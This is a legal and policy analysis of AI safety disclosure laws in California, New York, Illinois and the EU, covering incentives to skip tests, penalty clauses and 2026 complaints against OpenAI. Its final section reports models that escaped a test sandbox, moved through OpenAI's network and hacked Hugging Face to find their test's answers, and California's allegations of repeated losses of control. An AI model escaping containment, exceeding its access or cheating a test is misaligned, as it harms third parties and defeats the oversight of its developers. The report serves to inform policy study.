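Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American law rewarded chemical manufacturers for not studying the long-term effects of their products. People who believed that a chemical had made them ill had to produce scientific evidence that it could cause their illness. The manufacturer was usually best placed to do that research, but if it did none, the victims generally had no case. If it did the research and found a danger, the victims' lawyers could use the findings as evidence against it.

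The market did little to correct this. Testing whether a chemical caused cancer cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s, and customers tended to assume that products were safe. An illness might appear decades after exposure, and by then the managers who had skipped the test had often left. Wagner also cites a study of nine companies which suggested that when design work was split among many people, officials could wrongly assume that somebody else had done the safety tests.

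In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, estimated that 25% of drugs and their ingredients had no toxicity information at all. The share was 38% for pesticides and their ingredients, and about 80% for the roughly 48,500 other chemicals in commerce, which were largely unregulated. Drugs and pesticides generally had to pass tests before companies could sell them. The testing rules may not explain the whole gap, since people swallow drugs on purpose and would want some testing anyway. But large-volume chemicals were no better studied than small-volume ones, which suggests that companies weren't simply focusing their testing where the most people were exposed.

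The Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the EPA pursued DuPont, contained both kinds of duty. Companies had to report evidence of a substantial risk if they knew of it, so a company that had never looked had nothing to report. The EPA could also order tests, but only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure to it would be substantial, and the agency often needed data to make such a finding. By 1989 it had received complete test results for only six chemicals. Manufacturers also had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but only about 17% of those notices contained any information on long-term safety. Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests in 2016.

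*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) extends the argument to pollution and finds that companies that volunteered bad news could expect fines and tighter rules. Wagner also describes an exception in which companies had reason to do research. The EPA assumed by default that even the smallest dose of many cancer-causing substances did some harm. Research could then only improve a substance's standing, so industry paid for it, including work on chloroform that indicated some exposure was safe.

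### Thin frameworks

SB 53 is closer to the chemical law's reporting duty than to a testing rule. It doesn't specify any test that a developer must run. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, starting when it *discovers* the incident. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and a developer that barely monitors its models is less likely to discover this.

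A developer's testing duties come from its own framework, which it must follow and whose assessments it must summarize. Each test it promises in the framework can therefore hurt it, because skipping the test breaks the law and running it may produce a result that the developer has to publish.

Suppose one lab promises in its framework to run 20 specific biology and hacking tests before every release, and a rival promises only "appropriate testing". If both run the same 15 tests, the first lab has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A lawyer advising either lab would recommend the vaguer wording.

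Developers can also choose tests that reveal little. *Test Design*, an economics paper on sellers who decide what information to produce, predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate such markets. A framework in which a developer promises only to say whether a model crossed a threshold fits that prediction, since readers can't tell a score of 0.20 from one of 0.79 if both fall below the threshold.

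The incentive has limits, because the framework must still cover the law's ten topics and the developer must review it every year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a company that has already promised 20 tests can't drop to five without publishing its reasons. Large developers' frameworks became fuller as the legal deadlines approached, but a newcomer with no earlier framework has more freedom to start with a thin one.

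The California Legislature's analysis of the bill calls it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as foundational but limited, and asks whether disclosure-based regulation is enough for catastrophic risks. Such regulation is probably not enough if developers can decide what there is to disclose.

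### Why labs test anyway

Large AI developers do run dangerous-capability evaluations, including many that no law requires. Some of this work has commercial value. A hacking test also measures programming skill, and a drug company may want to know how well a model understands virology. Developers also need test results to design safeguards that block dangerous requests without refusing too many harmless ones. And $1 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

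Avoiding tests also protects an AI developer less than it protected a chemical company. A chemical's victims might fall ill 20 years later and never learn why, while outsiders can start testing a model on the day of its release. Suppose that if the model is dangerous, outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering it, and withdrawing the model would cost the lab $60 million. If there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, skipping the test costs the lab $3 million on average. That is more than the $1.2 million it expected to lose by testing, so it runs the test. The incentive to test is much weaker for models that the developer uses only internally.

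**Liability for harm.** Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that strict liability removes the difference between mandatory and voluntary disclosure, because customers who are sure of compensation don't need to know the risk. In their model, a negligence rule, under which only careless companies pay, does not change that difference.

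The victims in that model are customers, whereas most victims of a biological attack would be strangers to the lab. Strict liability could still give the lab a reason to test, because ignorance of the danger would be no defence. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion attack, and that the lab could remove the danger during the delay. Releasing the model untested would then cost the lab $10 million on average, so testing is clearly worthwhile. If the lab would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, that average falls to $1 million, slightly too little to justify testing. Victims might also face the problem that Wagner described, because it is harder to show that a model helped an attacker if nobody measured what the model could do.

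The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer that has signed therefore can't leave out biological weapons, although it still chooses many of the tests. If its tests for European officials produce a bad result, a reassuring verdict on the same model in its Californian report would be at least a half-truth.

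### Making ignorance less attractive

The most direct remedy is to require developers to run named tests. Myers, Puller and West's *Effects of Mandatory Energy Efficiency Disclosure in Housing Markets* studied a rule that required home sellers to give buyers a certified energy audit. Prices came to reflect energy efficiency more closely than they did for similar homes nearby, and people invested more in saving energy. The evidence suggested that sellers had known as little about efficiency as buyers, so a rule that covered only what sellers already knew would have achieved little. AI developers have more reason to resist than home sellers, who don't risk a $20 million delay by getting an energy audit.

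Named tests can also be too narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but no longer. AI tests go out of date much faster than mattress tests. A legislature would do better to name the risks in the statute and let an expert office keep the list of tests current. The office would also have to set a minimum effort, or a developer could comply by asking its model 50 questions without giving it any tools.

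A cheaper remedy is to make developers state which tests they didn't run and why, so that officials can see what is missing. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it announced that it would retire its DNA-screening test. The rule needs a reference list of tests, since no developer can name every test it didn't run. Developers might also routinely use "not relevant to this model" as an excuse, or falsely say that they skipped a test they ran and failed. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors can't detect this last kind of lie but that the state sometimes can, because it can demand documents and question people under oath.

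Officials could presume that a model is dangerous in any area its developer left untested, as the EPA did with carcinogens. A lab that skipped the biology evaluation would have to apply the safeguards for a dangerous model. If these cost more than the $1.2 million it expects to lose by testing, it would test. Officials would not have to prove what anyone knew, but the presumption could be wasteful for a model that is obviously too weak to be dangerous.

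Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge is harder. Wagner (2024) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that tort law, which compensates people for wrongs, should have a new role against companies that escape liability by controlling the research. Lin (2010) goes further in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* and proposes that courts treat the failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, even if nobody can show an injury.

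American courts already treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated the company as knowing about the patent. Under the Court's test, a person must have believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

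A lab that sees a 10% chance of a bad result would probably not meet that standard. A lab might meet it if its pilot study produced alarming answers and its managers then cancelled the full evaluation. But managers who understood the rule could cancel the pilot study too, or avoid writing down their suspicions. Developers also drop tests for good reasons, so an honest developer would need to record its reasons when it drops one, in case it is later accused of avoiding the results.

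## Penalty clauses in the AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois set the same maximum penalty for a false safety report as for a missing one. The European Union does the same for developers of general-purpose models. For other AI products, it sets a lower maximum for giving false answers to national authorities than for most other breaches.

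The table compares the penalties in California's SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026, Illinois's act, and Article 101 of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out Article 101. All the amounts are maximums except the daily ones, which are fixed.

| | California | New York and Illinois | EU, general-purpose models |
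|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Missing or non-compliant document | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| Unreported safety incident | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| Breaking one's own framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | No separate rule |
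| Missing registration, or a false one left uncorrected | No registration | $1,000 a day | No separate rule |
| Who imposes it | A court, if the Attorney General sues | The same, but an agency imposes the daily penalty | The European Commission |

Illinois also applies its $1 million and $3 million limits to a developer that fails to have its yearly audit.

The registration in New York and Illinois is a short statement of who owns the developer, where its offices are and whom officials can contact. A developer pays $1,000 for each day it goes without a registration and the same for each day it leaves false information uncorrected, or $365,000 for a full year of either. This is the clearest example in these laws of equal penalties for missing and false disclosures.

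California, New York and Illinois all forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but their main penalty clauses cover only large developers. A developer with revenue of $400 million could therefore break the ban without risking the $1 million penalty. California's Attorney General could probably still seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

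California's cap applies to each violation, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose the fictional lab repeats a false denial in a system card, a blog post and a filing with the state. The Attorney General could claim three violations and ask for $3 million, while the lab would argue that it committed only one. In New York and Illinois, the same three statements might cost the lab $7 million if the second and third count as subsequent violations. Neither law specifies whether a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalized an earlier one.

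New York calculates penalties differently for social media companies. Under *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1103*, a company can owe up to $15,000 per violation per day if it fails to submit a required report or "materially omits or misrepresents required information" in one. A company whose report is 67 days late can therefore owe more than the maximum for an AI developer's first violation.

Illinois also has a timing problem. Governor JB Pritzker signed its act in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The ban on false statements starts then, but the duty to have a framework begins only in January 2028. The risk assessments that a large developer must summarize are those it conducted under its framework, so for a year Illinois will penalize false statements about catastrophic risk but require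 few disclosures about it. This should matter little in practice, because the largest developers must also comply with the laws of California and New York.

### Withheld results and "compliant" documents

The state laws ban false and misleading statements, which covers half-truths, but they don't expressly ban omissions. A lab that withholds a bad result can still face a penalty, because the same clause penalizes developers that fail to publish a "compliant document". A transparency report that omits the result of an assessment under the framework may not comply.

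This route has a large advantage for the Attorney General, who would not have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading, whereas investors must identify one after *Macquarie*. It works more like Section 11 of the Securities Act, under which leaving out a required fact is enough for liability.

The exception for good faith applies only to the ban on false and misleading statements, so on paper the law oddly gives less protection to an innocent omission than to an innocent false statement. A lab has a defence if a careful employee misreports a score by honest mistake, but not if the same employee mistakenly leaves the score out. A court should still set a low penalty for the omission, because the amount depends on severity.

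The route's weakness is the word "summaries". A lab could argue that a summary of 40 tests need not mention each one. That argument is weak if the missing result is the only one above the warning threshold, but stronger if that result is one of several mixed results.

### Good faith and reasonableness

The good-faith exception covers only statements that are both sincere and reasonable. Suppose a lab makes a serious attempt to draw out its model's abilities, reports a score of 0.62 on a biology test, and claims that the model is below its threshold. If a university team later reaches 0.85 with a new technique, the lab's claim was wrong, but the exception should still protect it. The exception would not protect a head of safety who sincerely called the model harmless after watching one demonstration, because that belief was unreasonable. Nor would it protect a manager who published a plausible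 score while privately believing that the test was broken.

The scope of the exception depends on what courts accept as reasonable. AI testing has few settled standards, so a developer that used the same methods as its competitors will have a good argument even if those methods are weak. The exception could become narrower as testing improves, since a method that was reasonable in 2026 may look careless by 2029.

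The laws don't specify who must prove good faith. Courts usually place that burden on whoever relies on an exception, which would help the Attorney General.

The ban also covers only statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. A false claim that a model can't help with ordinary fraud would usually fall outside it. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A lab accused of lying about a biology result might argue that its model had only repeated what was in textbooks, so the statement did not concern catastrophic risk.

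A developer may redact material only if this is *necessary* for one of the reasons the law allows. A report with an unnecessary redaction is presumably not compliant, so the $1 million cap would apply even if the redaction's label were accurate. But none of the three laws requires developers to send officials the unredacted report, so an official who doubts a label would have to investigate.

### How California's clause changed during 2025

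SB 53 nearly had graded penalties. The version from early July 2025 set separate maximums for ordinary violations and for wilful or reckless ones, but left the amounts blank. On 16 July a committee of the State Assembly replaced these with three tiers, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In the table, "danger" means a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

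| Violation | Maximum penalty in the July text |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, and creates no danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation |
| Knowing but creates no danger, or unknowing but creates danger | $100,000 |
| Knowing, and creates danger | $1 million, then $10 million |

The tiers did not distinguish false reports from missing ones, but in practice they would have treated the two differently. The committee's example of a lowest-tier violation was a late report, which the developer could correct by publishing it. A lie is nearly always a knowing violation, so the penalty would have started at $100,000, and a lie that hid a dangerous capability could have reached the top tier.

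Under these tiers, the fictional lab could have faced a penalty of $100,000 for deliberately publishing nothing and $1 million for a first lie. If the lie had a one-in-ten chance of being penalized, the expected penalty would have been the same for both. A repeated lie would have had an expected penalty of $1 million, making it more expensive than publishing nothing. These figures depend on the assumption that a missing report does not itself create danger. A court might have disagreed if the lab had released a dangerous model without any warning.

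The July text also covered the fictional lab's situation. If a model reached one of its developer's own danger thresholds for the first time, that counted as a critical safety incident, and the developer had to report it to the Attorney General within 15 days. The published report had to state whether the model had reached a threshold, so a lab could not have argued that a general request for "summaries" let it choose whether to disclose this.

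The July text, which would have required auditors from 2030, forbade them to knowingly "omit a material fact" from an audit report, with a maximum penalty of only $10,000. Its ban for developers covered only false and misleading statements, although the rule for auditors shows that the drafters knew how to prohibit omissions.

The Legislature had removed most of this by September. It dropped the audits, added the good-faith exception, made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of 11 September with the same title, attributes the changes to concerns among the bill's opponents.

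The cut from $10 million to $1 million affected only second or later violations that were both knowing and dangerous. In the July text, the maximum for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. For harmless and unknowing violations, the maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and developers lost the right to correct a first one without penalty.

Courts must consider severity, so they can still penalize a late report lightly and a lie heavily. But the final law has no tiers to guide them. Until courts have decided some cases, developers and their lawyers can't tell how much worse a court would consider a lie.

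### What New York removed

New York also cut its penalties by a factor of ten. The original act, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), set maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that replaced it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

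The amendment dropped the word "knowingly", so the Attorney General can penalize false statements more easily. But it also dropped the ban on misleading omissions, which was the Attorney General's clearest basis for penalizing a withheld fact.

Other amendments make up for some of that loss. The original act required a developer to publish its safety protocol but not its test results. The amended act requires a summary of results, so a missing result can make the report non-compliant. The ban on false statements now covers anything a developer claims about catastrophic risk, such as a remark in an interview, not just claims connected with the required documents.

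The amendment removed a useful rule about records. Under the original act, a developer had to record its tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure, and keep the records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The Attorney General could also see the safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Without such records, an investigator will find it harder to show that a developer ran a test, let alone that it hid the result. The amended act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt further reporting requirements, so it could restore part of this by regulation.

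The original act let the Attorney General seek a court order as well as a penalty, such as an order requiring a developer to publish a missing document. The amended penalty clause mentions only money. An order would have been valuable because a developer that can afford the penalty can otherwise pay it and still withhold the document.

### Refusals and false answers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate penalty rules for general-purpose models, such as those that power chatbots, and for AI systems, the products that companies build and sell for particular uses.

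Article 99 covers systems. As adopted in 2024 and reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, it has three levels:

- Using AI in a prohibited way can bring a fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million.
- Breaking most other duties can bring up to 3% or €15 million.
- Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to national authorities can bring up to 1% or €7.5 million.

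For most companies, the higher of the two figures at each level is the limit. For small ones, it is the lower.

Lying to an official is therefore the least serious of the three, and can carry a smaller fine than refusing to answer. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must demonstrate on request that the system complies with the Act. Refusing to do so breaks a duty at the 3% level, while giving a false answer falls under the 1% level.

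Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion has broken a rule and an authority asks about it. If the company answers honestly, it faces the maximum fine of €30 million. If it lies and the authority finds out, it pays €40 million, of which €30 million is for the breach and €10 million for the lie. Lying therefore lowers the company's expected fine unless the authority has at least a 75% chance of exposing the lie.

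The order probably comes from European competition law, which fines companies up to 10% of turnover for joining a cartel but only up to 1% for misleading investigators. It treats the lie as a procedural offence and the cartel as the real harm. This reasoning is weaker for AI safety, because officials often need the company's answer to learn that there is any harm to investigate.

For general-purpose models, by contrast, Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for developers that ignore a formal request for information, supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", or refuse to let officials examine their models. The limit is 3% of turnover or €15 million. The word "incomplete" matters most because it covers a withheld fact even if no one shows that the omission made another statement misleading.

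It is less clear whether this part of Article 101 covers false information that nobody requested. The clause mentions false information immediately after requests, so a developer could argue that it covers only false answers to requests. If that is right, a false claim in a safety report that the developer sent unprompted would be punishable only if it also broke another rule in the Act. Officials can avoid the argument by asking the developer a specific question after they receive the report.

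The European Commission can fine a developer only for acting intentionally or negligently, so it can't fine a careful developer for an honest mistake. California has a similar exception, but the European protection also covers missing documents and omissions.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into compliance. In 2026, the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

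### The caps beside a large developer's revenue

The American caps are fixed sums, while the European caps rise with a company's revenue. The table shows the caps for a developer at SB 53's revenue threshold, for one the size of OpenAI, which reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, and for a group the size of Google's parent, Alphabet, which had more than $400 billion.

| Yearly revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million | 3% of revenue |
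|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 18 hours | $15 million |
| $13 billion | 0.008% | 40 minutes | $390 million |
| $400 billion | 0.00025% | 80 seconds | $12 billion |

A $3 million penalty in New York or Illinois would equal about two hours of revenue for a company of OpenAI's size. Some AI developers lose money, but the penalty would still have little effect on one with billions in revenue.

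The European maximum fine could deter the fictional lab if the lab were large enough. Lying would gain the lab $20 million, so with a one-in-ten chance of a fine, the fine must reach $200 million before lying stops being profitable. A maximum of 3% of turnover reaches that figure at a turnover of about $6.7 billion. For a lab with a turnover of $500 million, the maximum would be €15 million, which is too low. A smaller developer may therefore have more reason to lie in Europe than a larger one with the same gain.

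This assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, which it may not do. It has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during its review of the company's purchase of WhatsApp. That was less than half of the applicable 1% limit. For a company of OpenAI's size, a fine at the same fraction of the Article 101 limit would still be more than a hundred times California's maximum.

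### Free speech and compulsory reports

In the United States, a law that requires developers to publish reports is harder to defend in court than one that forbids them to lie to customers. The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak, so a state may have to justify requiring it to publish a report. False or misleading commercial speech, such as false advertising, has no First Amendment protection.

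How strong a justification the state needs depends on what it requires the company to say. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services in advertisements, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts apply strict scrutiny to many other kinds of compelled speech. The state must then show that it has a compelling interest and that no narrower law would protect that interest, which states often can't do.

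*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with them. X, formerly Twitter, argued that this forced it to take positions on disputed political questions. The Ninth Circuit held that X was likely to succeed. It found that the reports were not commercial speech, because they went beyond the terms on which X offered its service and asked for opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the disputed parts.

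A few weeks before that decision, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court upheld an order blocking another California reporting rule, which required online businesses to assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content. Those reports went only to the state, so keeping AI safety reports confidential may not be enough to protect a law from a similar challenge.

AI safety reports contain both facts and opinions. A model's score of 0.83 on a biology test is a fact about the developer's product, but experts disagree about whether it amounts to a catastrophic risk. A rule that requires developers to report scores, prompts and the number of runs is therefore probably easier to defend in court than one that requires an overall verdict, and it would also make reports easier to check.

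California can reasonably argue that SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and doesn't tell them what to conclude, but the state's social media law also let companies write their own definitions. The better argument is that a system card accompanies a product and describes what it can do, much like a safety label. The state also has a stronger interest in preventing biological attacks than in learning how a website defines disinformation.

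The ban on false statements could also face a challenge, at least outside commercial speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours and rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. An executive's essay on the future of AI might therefore have more protection than a system card. But California's courts have interpreted commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court applied the term to press releases and letters in which Nike defended conditions in its suppliers' factories, because they were partly meant to keep customers.

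SB 53 provides that if a court invalidates one part of the law, the rest remains in force. A court could therefore strike down the compulsory reports and leave the ban on false statements, which would give developers a strong reason to publish as little as possible.

Companies have continued to bring such cases. X sued in June 2025 over the New York social media law with the $15,000 daily penalty. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that it compelled speech and took trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. Even a final victory for California in that case would not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional, because training data is a more factual subject than catastrophic risk.

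### Federal proposals

The federal government has made the same argument against state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, including any that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order also created a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers must still comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

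Some members of Congress want much heavier penalties for withholding information than the states have. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over information on request. A developer that didn't comply would owe at least $1 million a day. If it gave false information, it could face prosecution under section 1001, the general law against lying to the federal government, and its managers could go to prison.

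Section 1001 could become relevant even without a new federal penalty. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though Illinois will accept only a federal standard that requires independent audits. If a developer chose this option and lied in a report to a federal agency, its managers could face up to five years in prison under Section 1001. If it told the same lie in a report to California, the company would face a penalty of at most $1 million under SB 53.

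## The first accusations and lawsuits over AI safety disclosures

Most of the accusations in 2026 concern OpenAI. None of the lawsuits had reached a verdict by early December. Critics say the company left required assessments out of its reports, and several states say it misled the public about safety. In the most serious incident, its models attacked another company, and the law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

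### Missing risk assessments

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. In May OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires. The framework covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes three tiers of increasing danger for each except manipulation. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not given any of the three models a tier in any category. The Midas Project also says that OpenAI published no assessment of loss of control.

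This resembles the fictional lab's report with no biology section. Anyone could find the gap by comparing the framework with the system cards, without access to OpenAI's models or records.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra at the highest level for cyber risk. OpenAI says the newer framework explains how these practices fit particular laws. The Midas Project objects that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

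The wording of the newer framework gives OpenAI a fairly good defence on the missing tiers. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it didn't expressly promise to publish the tiers. It also described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It set no tiers for manipulation, but that category may not matter in California, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation and the framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary for the European code of practice.

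The omission of loss of control is harder to justify. SB 53 counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk, and OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from this risk. The law required OpenAI to summarize any such estimate for Astra, and if OpenAI made none, it may have violated its framework. OpenAI could answer that it covered part of the subject under another name. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, rates the model's capacity for AI self-improvement, which the framework treats as one source of loss of control. But the framework also lists deception and misalignment with human intent as sources.

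The Midas Project's earlier complaint, in February 2026, was about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cyber risk. The Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the system card.

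Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity in the rule before the release, and that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the relevant ability. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes. A court would therefore have to interpret a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself, then decide whether OpenAI had reasonably judged that the rule didn't cover its model. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, some experts raised the same doubt about the safeguards for models that OpenAI uses internally, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

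California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is not known to have brought a case over either complaint. In February a representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the office had demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and was also monitoring whether the industry complied with California law.

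### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting gap

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

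Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of a "critical safety incident", but it recognizes only four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
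- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack injured nobody and, as far as is known, caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three didn't apply. The fourth requires no injury, but it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to provoke it. KQED reports that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test. This is debatable because the test was meant to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. Still, the state concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

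It would therefore have been legal for OpenAI not to tell the state about the attack, and no penalty for withholding facts, however large, would have changed that. Even if the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it only to the Office of Emergency Services, so the public might not have heard of it. OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had told the public about a breach. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Their announcements suggest that some developers will disclose incidents without a legal duty, though there is no way to know how many incidents other developers have not disclosed.

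In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

OpenAI proposed narrowly defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would exclude an attack on the developer's own systems, even one that gave a model control over the computers that monitor it. It would also exclude a model flooding a public website with junk, because that would not expose anything confidential. A legislature that adopted the definition would close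 the gap that OpenAI's models exposed in July but leave these other cases uncovered.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but his work wasn't finished. By September he was saying that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own without a user's request. Developers would have had to report such an incident even if it hurt nobody. The Hugging Face attack fits SB 1047's description much better than it fits any of SB 53's four categories.

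### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable and that OpenAI had misled its customers and the public about how safely it tested its models.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges |
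|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from doing damage outside | It has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
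| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed safeguards during experiments and did not follow its own policies |

California also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems and reached foreign government databases that held health information. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) adds that agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software, and made about 17,000 edits to a wiki. These uploads and edits might not have counted as serious incidents under OpenAI's proposed definition.

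Some of the alleged assurances would be easier to prove misleading than others. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim that records can contradict, and a company will struggle to defend it after learning of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim. Claims about sandboxes are harder to judge. OpenAI wrote in its framework, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress means outgoing connections). This may have been literally true on the day of the attack, since the sandbox restricted connections until the models defeated it. But if OpenAI already knew of repeated escapes, the sentence looks more like a half-truth.

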